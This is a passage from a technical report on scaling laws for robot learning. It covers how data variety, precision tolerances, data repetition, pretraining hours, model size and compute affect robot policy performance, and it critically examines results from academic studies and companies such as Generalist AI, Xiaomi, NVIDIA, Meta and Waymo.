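But variety doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues advise people recording demonstrations to use similar movements and take similar amounts of time, because conflicting examples make a task harder to learn. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) questions whether more variety is always better, examining tasks, robot types and demonstrators separately. *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (Saxena et al., 2025) finds that variety in camera positions and spatial arrangements is especially important. Developers can measure such effects before collecting a large dataset. For example, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) estimates how performance changes as data is added for individual factors, such as camera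 position or table height.

### Extrapolating from six points

Lin and colleagues use their mouse-task curve to predict how much data a score of 0.99 would require:

1 − score = 1.263 × pairs^(−0.683)

Setting the left side to 0.01 gives about 1,190 pairs, 37 times as many as they tested. They left testing this prediction for future work.

The curve is based on six points, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs. An ordinary regression on those points gives a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 1.02 for the exponent. If the line is pivoted around the middle of the data, the lower exponent would require more than 200,000 pairs and the upper one only about 200. A developer could collect 200 pairs in a few weeks, but collecting 200,000 would be a huge project.

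The points don't lie on a straight line either. Going from one pair to two barely reduced the shortfall, while going from 16 to 32 cut it from 0.21 to 0.08, an exponent of about 1.4. The part-placing example above steepens in a similar way. If that continued, the robot would reach 0.99 sooner than the fitted curve predicts. But errors in the recordings or a gripper that slips, for example, may keep the shortfall above some floor, however many new rooms and objects are added. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such a floor may exist but left it out because six points are too few to estimate it.

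### The cost of precision

In many factories, unlike in homes, the parts and surroundings rarely change, but the robot has to place things very accurately. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied how much data this takes in three simulated tasks: pushing a square peg into a hole, stacking narrow blocks and rolling a ball to a target. They trained more than 100 policies, varying the amount of data and the tolerance, which for the peg is the clearance between it and the hole.

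At each tolerance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in the amount of data. For the peg, the exponent was 0.72 with 10 millimetres of clearance but only 0.19 with 4 millimetres. For the blocks, the exponent fell from 0.26 to 0.06 as their bases became narrower. The robot and learning method stayed the same within each task, so even one system does not have a single exponent.

Xu and colleagues propose a second law for the number of demonstrations *N* needed to reach a given success rate:

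log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

*P* is the tolerance in millimetres, *m* and *n* are fitted constants, and *c* is the finest tolerance the system can approach. As *P* gets closer to *c*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the data requirement grows without limit. For the peg, *c* is 2.35 millimetres. At a 70% success rate, *m* is 14.95 and *n* is 7.55, so with 5 millimetres of clearance

log₂ N = 14.95 / (5 − 2.35) + 7.55 ≈ 13.2

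which means about 9,400 demonstrations. The same formula, with the constants for each success rate, gives:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 70% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 730 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 1,700 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 3,200 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 9,400 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 100,000 | 29 million |

Reducing the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres multiplies the data needed for 70% success by 13, and reducing it to 4 millimetres multiplies the data by a further factor of nearly 11. Xu and colleagues give examples of training sets with 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the largest numbers in the table are extrapolations.

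The limit *c* depends on the whole system, and it can move a lot without any more data:

| Change to the peg task | Limit *c* |
|---|---|
| Original system | 2.35 mm |
| No wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the scene | 1.00 mm |

The demonstrations came from a program that had access to the exact position of every object. The original version made two small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. A more direct version went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues discarded its failures. The policy learned better from the direct version, and they believe this is because the original's corrections had paired similar-looking moments with different movements. For a developer close to the limit, a better camera or clearer demonstrations may help more than a very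 large increase in data.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than its close fit suggests. The peg curve has only five clearances, and the data requirement at each one comes from another fitted curve. The team did one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size and averaged the three best test results from that run, which makes the success rates somewhat optimistic. A formula with a different shape might fit these points nearly as well and make very different predictions below 4 millimetres.

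The experiments were also all run in simulation. Gao and colleagues warn that simulators with soft contact can let a tightly fitting part slide into place where the real part would jam. If that happened here, real robots would need even more data. The clearances are wide by factory standards, and Xu and colleagues name tolerances below a millimetre as a goal for industrial work. By their formula, none of the four peg systems they tested could reach such a tolerance with any amount of data.

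### Learning from the same data repeatedly

A developer who cannot collect more data can train on the existing recordings again. *Mind to Hand* (2025), a report on the robot model Lumo-1 from the robot maker Astribot, tests a formula for how much this helps. Researchers had originally developed the formula for language models:

validation loss = B / D′^β + E

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

*U* is the amount of unique data, *R* is the number of times the model repeats it after the first pass, and *D′* is the amount of new data that would be equally useful. The fitted constant *R** determines how quickly repetition loses its value.

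If *R** were 10, for example, 1,000 hours of recordings repeated once would be worth about 1,950 hours of new data. Ten repeats would bring the total to 7,300 hours, and 100 repeats would bring it to the maximum of 11,000. Using spare compute to repeat the dataset thousands of times would add almost nothing more.

The Astribot team compared the formula's predictions with measured validation loss on a pick-and-place dataset. The predictions closely matched the measurements for all three combinations they tried of original images and images altered with, for example, different lighting or camera angles. A model trained only on the original images did poorly on altered ones, while training with altered images reduced the loss. Training on altered copies of the same recordings can therefore help more than repeating them unchanged.

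The team tested the formula on one model and one dataset. Validation loss also does not reliably predict whether a robot succeeds. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the lower prediction error scored 0.72 on the real robot, while the one with the higher error scored 0.90. Xu and colleagues also found that prediction error did not reliably track success. The formula is useful for deciding when to stop repeating data, but it can't predict how many more towels the robot will fold.

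Simulation can get more out of recorded demonstrations than repetition can. Gao and colleagues describe MimicGen, which cuts demonstrations into segments, adapts them to new object positions and keeps the combinations that work in a simulator. MimicGen generated more than 50,000 demonstrations from about 200 human ones, and policies trained on the generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on additional human demonstrations. However, the generated demonstrations only recombine strategies from the original 200, and they contain few examples of recovering from a mistake because the system discards failures.

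### Beyond the tasks and ranges tested

The typical data study in the meta-analysis covered only a tenfold range of dataset sizes, and forecasts usually need to go much further. Improving from 67% success, the average best result in those studies, to 99% means cutting failures by a factor of 33. If the failure rate has no floor, the median data exponent of 0.217 implies that this would take about ten million times as much data. Lin and colleagues' exponent of 0.683 implies about 170 times as many environment-object pairs. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because both go well beyond the range in which anyone tested the curve.

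The tests also cover a narrow set of jobs. Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four short tabletop tasks. They think a robot that could handle unfamiliar tasks would need data from thousands of tasks, but they did not study how performance grows with the number of tasks. Neither their experiment nor the precision study covers reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts. There is not yet a comparable curve to extrapolate for long household jobs.

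Changing the starting model can make an old curve inaccurate, even for the same task. Lin and colleagues started with an image network that other researchers had trained. When they trained the same network from scratch on the same robot data, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The Toyota study found that pretraining reduced the need for task-specific data three- to fivefold. Improvements like these can lower the whole curve, so the data requirement may fall even if the exponent stays the same.

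Hours of recordings are also a poor input for these laws. Doubling DROID's hours in the same 564 scenes would probably help much less than recording the extra hours in 564 new ones. To use the results on variety, a forecaster needs to know how many different places, objects and tasks a dataset contains, but developers report these counts less consistently than hours.

Some newer systems add skills without retraining the model. In *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra turns a few demonstrations into reusable procedures and carries them out with existing robot tools. The system averaged 99.9% success on LIBERO and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, whose altered scenes had reduced earlier models to below 30%. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that its errors should fall as a power law of the useful experience it stores, but they have not measured an exponent. Scaling laws fitted to policies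 that learn by imitating thousands of demonstrations don't predict how quickly a system like this will improve.

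## Scaling results from company training runs

The laboratory studies mostly varied the number of demonstrations of a single task that a policy was trained on. Since late 2025, Generalist AI, Xiaomi and NVIDIA have instead varied the amount of pretraining data, using thousands of hours of mixed recordings. Few universities could afford to repeat these runs, and each company tested its own models and chose what to publish. All three found that more data helped throughout the range they tried, but their results on model size seem to conflict.

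### Prediction error falls with more data

Generalist AI pretrained versions of its GEN-0 model on different portions of its 270,000 hours of recordings. It then fine-tuned each version on 16 sets of tasks at once, from building with Lego to packing fast food. The main measure was the error in predicting the next movement in held-out recordings. The error fell on all 16 sets as pretraining data increased, following a power law:

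error = (D_c / D)^α

*D* is the number of recorded trajectories used for pretraining, and *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to the task set. The company uses such curves to estimate how much more data a customer's task would need. For handling clothes, it extends the curve to a billion trajectories.

This formula has no lower limit, but the real curve must have one, because two people can hang up the same shirt with different movements and no model can predict which movements a recording will contain.

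NVIDIA's experiment used video of people working with their hands. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it and fitted a different kind of law:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Under this law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by a fixed amount rather than a fixed fraction. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9983, but the formula can't be right as printed. The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, which makes the error zero at about 3,000 hours and negative at 20,000, impossible for a squared error. If *D* means thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the tested range, which is possible. It would still reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the law has to break down before that.

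*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a similar test with 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. Prediction error again fell with each increase in hours. Both teams saw overfitting in their smallest runs (1,000 to 2,000 hours for NVIDIA and 2,500 to 5,000 for Xiaomi), but none at 10,000 hours or more.

Prediction error can, however, be measured in different ways. Generalist AI compared eight pretraining datasets using both squared error and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model for proposing movements unlike the recorded one. On its real-world application tasks, one dataset produced the highest squared error and the lowest divergence of the eight. In the company's experience, models with low values of both do better when fine-tuned on demonstrations, while a high error with a low divergence can help in later reinforcement learning. A forecaster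 with only one of the two curves could therefore pick the wrong model.

### Success on real robots

Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on robots. Versions of its model with more pretraining succeeded more often after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task data. Different people collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, which reduces the risk that the model had already seen the test setting. The company plots standard errors but doesn't say how many rollouts it ran.

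Xiaomi's robot test required more transfer. The team gave the same second stage of training on robot data to the four pretrained versions of its 5-billion-parameter model and to a fifth version with no pretraining on movements. The robots then performed familiar tasks, such as storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas, in rooms and with objects that were absent from training.

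| Pretraining on movements | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours gave a larger gain than the next 17,500. From 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.30. The last doubling alone, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, gives 0.31. Both exponents are close to the average of 0.276 that Sartor and Thompson found in published studies.

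If that exponent held, 100,000 hours would bring failures down to about 15%. Reducing them to 1% would take about 800 million hours, or 40,000 times as many as the test used. Xiaomi stopped the scaling test at 20,000 hours because of its compute budget, although it trained its main model on more than 100,000. Testing that model on the same four tasks would show whether the curve holds at five times as many hours.

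Zheng and colleagues tested their models on a robot with 22 joints in each hand. They fine-tuned each model on up to 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks: rolling a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. NVIDIA (2026) names this study as the central research behind GR00T N1.7, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

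The score gives partial credit, so a robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 even if the cap stays on. The gap between the score and a perfect score shrank with an exponent of about 0.29. This is close to Xiaomi's figure, but the two measures are too different for the match to mean much.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, each doubling of human video raised the score by about 0.09 on average, so the gain that took 1,000 extra hours at the start took 10,000 at the end. They report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true only per doubling. If the trend continued, the score would reach 1.0 at around 165,000 hours. NVIDIA has since trained GR00T 2 on far more human video than that. 易 reports that adding human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. The tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier trend,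 but it shows that more video hasn't brought robots close to a perfect score in general.

The study also found that prediction error closely tracked the robot's score, whereas laboratory studies had found the link unreliable. But the study compared them at only five amounts of data, and any two quantities that change steadily as data increases will be correlated. This correlation therefore doesn't show that prediction error could identify the better of two models trained on the same amount of data.

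### GEN-1 and the 99% success rate

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices. It reports average success of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. These averages match the three tasks for which it gives separate figures:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | GEN-1's reported streak |
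|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | over 100 |

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Its pretraining data included no robots, so the model had to learn the task and the robot's body together. Training also included reinforcement learning, and Generalist doesn't say whether the hour includes the robot's own practice during it. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0.

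The streaks are impressive, but they can't replace a count of all attempts. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time would need about 2,800 attempts on average to fold 200 boxes in a row, which would take a little over nine hours at GEN-1's folding speed. If the company filmed for days and showed the best stretch, the true rate could be below 99%. Choosing the best stretch matters less for block packing, which GEN-1 did more than 1,800 times in a row. Even a robot with a 99.5% success rate would need over a million attempts on average to do that, so GEN-1's rate was almost certainly higher.

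The improvement from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for scaling, because Generalist describes the unpretrained model as a from-scratch version of GEN-0. The jump from 64% to 99% is harder to attribute to scaling, because GEN-1 had more data and compute but also better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Generalist says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model.

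More data alone is very unlikely to explain why failures fell from 36% to 1%. The collection grew by a factor of about 1.9, which would imply an exponent of 5.8, nearly 20 times Xiaomi's. The other changes probably account for most of the improvement, and a forecast based only on hours of data would have missed it.

Results also depend on the choice of tasks. Xiaomi fine-tuned its main model on four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, with an average of nine hours of data for each. The model succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 40%. GEN-1 did much better with much less data, but on different tasks. Generalist says the model fell short of 99% success on some tasks.

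The company's next model, GEN-1.5, needs even less data to attempt a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports 59% success on ten short, simple tasks after the model received one demonstration of each, with no retraining. Ten small parameter updates using five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83%. Prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining, but the team changed the architecture and algorithms during that time, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of data either.

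### Do robot models need to be larger?

For GEN-0, Generalist AI trained models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured their prediction error on a long task excluded from training. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the larger two kept getting better. The company compares this to "ossification", in which a model loses its ability to absorb more data. Researchers had seen that effect in language models with only about 10 million parameters.

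The company calls the change a "phase transition", but it reports no results for models between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the stalling could start anywhere in that range, and it could be gradual. The published evidence is also about prediction error, so it doesn't show how much worse the small model would do on a robot.

Xiaomi trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of data. None stalled, and prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data. The team suggests that a few billion parameters may already be enough for this dataset, which would make data the main bottleneck. The Decoder takes the same view in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*.

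The robot trials don't clearly support that conclusion. Success rose from 61% to 75% and then 79% as the models grew, an average of about nine percentage points per doubling in size. Doubling the data added about seven. Data appears to matter much more in the overall results partly because Xiaomi varied it over a wider range and included a model with no pretraining on movements. The last doubling of data added six points, compared with four for the last doubling of model size.

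These differences are too small to rank the two inputs without many trials. For storing shoes, the three model sizes scored 58%, 75% and 92%. Xiaomi gives no trial count for this test, but the scores would be consistent with 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12. If there were 12 trials, the Wilson interval would be 32–81% for the smallest model and 65–99% for the largest.

The two companies' findings may not conflict, because they tested very different combinations of model size and data. GEN-0's largest model had about 26,000 parameters per hour of data in the full collection, while Xiaomi's smallest had 130,000 per hour in its test. A small model may therefore have enough capacity for 20,000 hours of recordings but not for 270,000. Parameters per hour is only a crude measure, since most of Xiaomi's parameters came from a pretrained vision-language model. Settling the question would require training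 models of several sizes on both amounts of data. NVIDIA's experiment doesn't answer it, because Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the size of their model.

### Comparing the runs and checking them

| Run | Input varied | Range | Outcome | Robot trials | Outside training conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Pretraining data | Portions of 270,000 hours | Lower prediction error, higher success | Count not given | No, fine-tuned on each task |
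| GEN-0 | Model size | 1–7 billion parameters | Smallest stalled in prediction error | None reported by size | Yes, an unseen task |
| GEN-1 | Data, compute and methods together | 270,000 to over 500,000 hours | 64% to 99% success | Streaks only | No, about an hour of robot data per task |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Pretraining data | 2,500–20,000 hours | 53% to 75% success | Count not given | Yes, new rooms and objects |
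| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Model size | 2.6–10.5 billion parameters | 61% to 79% success | Count not given | Yes, new rooms and objects |
| GR00T N1.7 research | Human video | 1,000–20,000 hours | Score of 0.30 to 0.71 | About 100 per amount of data | No, fine-tuned on each task |

The simplest improvement would be for companies to publish the number of trials and successes for every task, including sessions that went badly. NVIDIA did something close to this for GR00T 2. According to 易, the model attempted to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each. For 97 successes, the Wilson interval is 92–99%. However, NVIDIA's *EgoScale* is inconsistent, giving 16 trials for the bottle task in one place and 12 in another.

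Companies would also need to show how closely their tests resemble the training data. The Decoder notes that critics faulted Physical Intelligence for saying that π0.7, a successor to π0.5, was generalising when it may have been recalling similar examples. For one GEN-1.5 demonstration, sweeping a block into a bowl, Generalist searched descriptions of about 1.9 million training scenes and showed the closest matches. Doing this for every test task would let readers judge how new the tasks were. For GEN-1, outsiders would also need results with each new technique removed in turn.

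To check a scaling result, other laboratories need the versions trained on smaller amounts of data as well as the finished model. GR00T N1.7 is free to download, but NVIDIA trained it on about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 of simulation, so it isn't one of the five models on the scaling curve. Xiaomi has promised to release its code and models, and NVIDIA planned to do the same for GR00T 2 in December 2026. With the smaller-data versions, other laboratories could repeat the robot tests without paying for the training. The tests would still be slow, because confirming the gain from 69% to 75% at Xiaomi's last doubling of data would take about 880 rollouts of each version.

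## Experiments on training compute and model size

Xiaomi's test of model size trained every model on the same recordings, so the larger models also used more compute. Such a test can't show how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data, or how much performance would improve with ten times the compute. To answer those questions, researchers have to train models of many sizes for many lengths of time, and few robotics groups have done so.

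### Finding the best model for each budget

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the same amount of compute can train a small model on many tokens or a large model on few. With 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The smallest model may lack the capacity to learn everything in its data, while the largest is trained on too little data to learn much. For a fixed amount of compute, the curve of error against model size is therefore U-shaped, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The model at the lowest point of the curve is called compute-optimal.

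Researchers repeat this at several budgets and keep only the lowest error at each. These points form the compute-optimal envelope, to which they usually fit a power law with a floor:

error = A × C^(−c) + E

*C* is training compute and *E* is the floor. The envelope is more useful for forecasting than the curve of any single model, which flattens once that model is too small for its budget. Researchers also fit the size and data of the best models:

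best model size ∝ C^a

best amount of data ∝ C^b

Since compute is proportional to size times data, *a* and *b* should add up to 1. If both are 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times larger and ten times as much data.

### Games and a robot arm

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied this method in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024). Their main dataset was 8.6 years of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge*, and they also used 14 days of recordings of people operating a robot arm. Some of their models predicted the next image, as a world model does, and others predicted the player's next action, as a robot policy does.

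| Prediction | Form of each input image | Model-size exponent *a* | Data exponent *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Next action | A single input | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The first row closely matches the usual result for language models. The last two rows imply nearly opposite ways to use more compute on the same task. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 2.1 times larger and use 4.8 times the data if each image is 540 tokens, but make the model 4.6 times larger and use 2.2 times the data if each image is a single input.

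Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference to how much computation the model does for each action. It processes 556 tokens per action (540 image tokens and 16 action tokens), but only the 16 action tokens count towards its training error, so even a small model does a lot of computation per prediction and keeps improving for a long time. The number of tokens per image also matters for predicting images. On the robot recordings, *a* rose as the team increased that number from 16 to 256.

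The exponents also depend on the fitting method. For the last row, fitting a formula to the full training curves gives *a* = 0.47 instead of 0.66, which would slightly favour data over model size. The third row uses only this method, because the models were still improving when training ended. Its paper gives best model sizes of 2 million parameters at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 11 million at 10¹⁹, which imply an exponent of about 0.74, more than twice the fitted one. A robot developer therefore can't safely assume that an exponent from someone else's model applies to their own.

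The scaling law for image prediction held up better. The team tested it by training a model with 894 million parameters, using ten times as much compute as in the runs used to fit the law. When the model's error came closest to the lowest error predicted for the compute spent, its size and the amount of data it had trained on closely matched the predicted optimum. However, the experiments assume there is enough data that the model never needs to see the same recording twice, and few robot developers have that much.

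### RoboJEPA

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) ran a compute-scaling experiment on real robot data. Their world model, built mainly at Meta, predicts a compressed description of the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. A planner tries thousands of possible action sequences in the model and picks one whose predicted result best matches a photograph of the goal.

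The team trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets, which contain 6,692 hours of robot actions. Training compute ranged from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. The maximum is close to the largest robot-specific training compute that Epoch AI could separate out in its inventory.

They measured how well each model predicted nine steps ahead in unfamiliar scenes, using real DROID recordings and simulated kitchens. They then fitted four kinds of curve to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked them against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The best was a "second-order" power law, whose exponent changes with compute:

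error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

It missed the larger models' errors by an average of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 in simulation. The ordinary power law missed by 0.0020 and 0.0037. The other two formulas, which allow the curve to change slope at a certain scale, also did worse than the second-order law. With the published constants, the two power laws give these errors on DROID:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ordinary power law | Second-order power law |
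|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.286 | 0.288 |
| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.208 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited | 0.182 | 0.218 |

The curves almost coincide over most of the tested range but imply different amounts of remaining improvement. If a company used its spare compute to scale up 5,000-fold from 10²³ FLOP, the jump that the overhang argument allows for, the error would fall by about 12% on the ordinary curve and 2% on the second-order one. In simulation, the estimated floors are even further apart, at 0.075 and 0.171.

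The second-order law is better supported, but it was extrapolated only a short way. One training step takes about 3.8 times as much compute for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 2-billion one, so if both trained for a similar number of steps, the test went only about four times beyond the fitted range. The team also used the two largest sizes to choose among the formulas, so no larger model was left as an independent check.

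Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturating the available data, and that further improvement will probably require more varied recordings. But the fitted error floor also depends on the training method: it fell without any new recordings when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two in the final phase, and added sharper images. The new method used more compute per step but gave lower errors above roughly 10²¹ FLOP.

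In simulation, different abilities appeared at different amounts of training compute. With a model trained on around 10²⁰ FLOP, the planner could move the arm to a target, and at about 3 × 10²⁰ it could do so while holding an object. With the longer prediction training, it began to get around obstacles at about 10²¹ and to push objects towards a target at about 10²². The prediction error falls smoothly across this range, so a forecaster couldn't have predicted from the error curve alone when each ability would appear.

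On a real arm, grasping success rose from 30% with the smallest model to 67% with the largest, and lifting success rose from 2% to 50%. Success at picking and placing rose only from 17% to 27%, and the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the largest, at 31%. The paper reports 30 attempts per model and task, which gives Wilson intervals of 17–48% and 49–81% for the two grasping results. The 2% for lifting can't come from 30 attempts, so that task may have had more. The larger models had also used more compute, so these trials don't separate the effects of size and longer training.

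### Waymo's study of driving

Driving is navigation rather than manipulation, but it offers far more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers (447,000 in its detailed table). The models use five seconds of history to predict how eight road users, such as cars and pedestrians, will move over the next 11 seconds. They work from a processed list of positions, roads and traffic lights instead of camera images.

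Waymo trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is training compute. Waymo describes this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as data, which refers to the ratio of the exponents. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples.

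The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Much of the data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight, so a model needs many examples to learn the rarer situations. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language does. If manipulation is similar, robot developers would need much more data before very large models were worth training. Smaller models would also be easier to run on a robot's onboard hardware. But a household robot following open-ended instructions may need more stored knowledge than a car.

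Prediction error fell as a power law in compute, but the fit improved considerably when the team added a floor, a minimum error that more compute would not remove. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in traffic, but the team can't rule out limited data, overlapping training examples or details missing from the processed list.

Waymo then fine-tuned the models to plan the car's movements along a given route and tested them in closed loop, where each action changed what the model saw next. A 30-second simulated drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as pretraining compute rose, and a power law with a floor also fitted this trend, but the team cautions that its compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law. The failure count also mixes collisions with harmless differences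 in driving style, so it doesn't measure how much safer the larger models would be on the road.

### Using a much larger pretrained backbone

Developers can also increase model size by using a larger backbone that someone else trained. *ScaleVLA* compares frozen backbones with 2 to 552 billion parameters, each connected to the same kind of action network, which is trained on the same demonstrations. In simulated kitchens, with 100 demonstrations per task, backbones with 2 to 32 billion parameters all gave success rates of 43–46%, while the largest reached 54.9%. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-PRO, the largest scored 45.1% and no other backbone exceeded 31.3%.

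This is evidence against Michael's argument that robots have little use for a bigger backbone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest backbone comes from a different developer, DeepSeek, and has a different design. Among the others, one with 32 billion parameters scored 22.8% on LIBERO-PRO, lower than either of the ones with 2 billion. On a real robot, the largest backbone plugged in a charger in nine out of ten attempts, compared with four out of ten for a backbone with 2 billion parameters. If both were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

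### Whether lower validation loss means a better robot

The compute curves from Pearce and colleagues, RoboJEPA and Waymo all measure prediction error on recordings. A recording continues unchanged after a wrong prediction, so the curves don't measure how errors compound on a robot.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. Tested on a recording of a 100-step task, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong predictions. On the robot, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so the average is about five wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A second policy with the same error rate could do much better on the robot if it could recover from mistakes, but its validation loss might be the same.

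In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm dropping a green ball into a basket, and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success rates in 930 real rollouts. For each kind of policy, extra demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, but the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. The error also didn't predict which copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations would succeed more often, though each copy had only about ten rollouts, so much of the difference between copies was chance.

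Across different kinds of policy, ranking by validation error almost reversed the ranking by success rate. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This was partly because the policies plan different distances ahead, and errors grow with distance. The main problem, however, was that the arm never moved in 96% of that policy's rollouts. Both the training and held-out demonstrations began with a pause, so holding still counted as a correct prediction. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, while the validation error got slightly worse. Motionless frames had caused similar freezing in the Toyota study.

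Validation error was much more informative about success in rollouts where the arm moved. With 200 demonstrations, the models SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal validation errors and succeeded in 71% and 73% of these rollouts. Over all rollouts, they succeeded in 38% and 73%, because SmolVLA often failed to start moving the arm.

The training loss can mislead in another way. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing random noise that the training program adds to movements, and their loss measures how well they remove it, not the accuracy of the final movement. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the final movements stayed level or fell by up to 29%. A developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have stopped a tenth of the way through training.

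Pearce and colleagues argue that weak links like these come from training repeatedly on small datasets, and that loss is a good guide to performance when the data is always new. They reanalysed an earlier study of agents playing Atari games and NetHack and found correlations between loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every game. These games are much simpler than handling objects, and the demonstrations came from a highly skilled program. For robots, *UniWAM* (2026) reports that validation loss fell steadily as pretraining data grew from 250 to 5,000 hours, while success on real tasks rose. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with human video.

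These results are compatible with Cowling's, because loss and success usually improve together when a team scales up one training method. Waymo similarly notes that earlier driving studies that found no link between the two had compared models of different designs. A loss curve is therefore reasonable evidence that more of the same training will help, but poor evidence about which of two different robots is better.

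Even within one method, lower prediction error does not always bring more success on a particular task. With RoboJEPA's original training, prediction error fell predictably as compute increased, but a 300-million-parameter model often beat a one-billion-parameter model on the obstacle task. Success rose reliably with compute only after the team trained the models to predict further ahead.

Better offline tests could catch some of these failures. Cowling cites work in which error predicted success better when it was measured only during the critical parts of a task, such as the grasp. Cowling also proposes showing a policy the opening images of a demonstration and checking whether its commands would move the arm within a second. This test would take no robot time, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts how often a real arm gets stuck.

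## Processing power on board the robot

A developer pays for training compute once, in a data centre, but the trained policy has to run repeatedly on the robot, fast enough to keep up with the camera images. The onboard computer therefore limits which policies the robot can use. One of the oldest forecasts in robotics is based mainly on how fast such computers improve.

### Moravec's forecast

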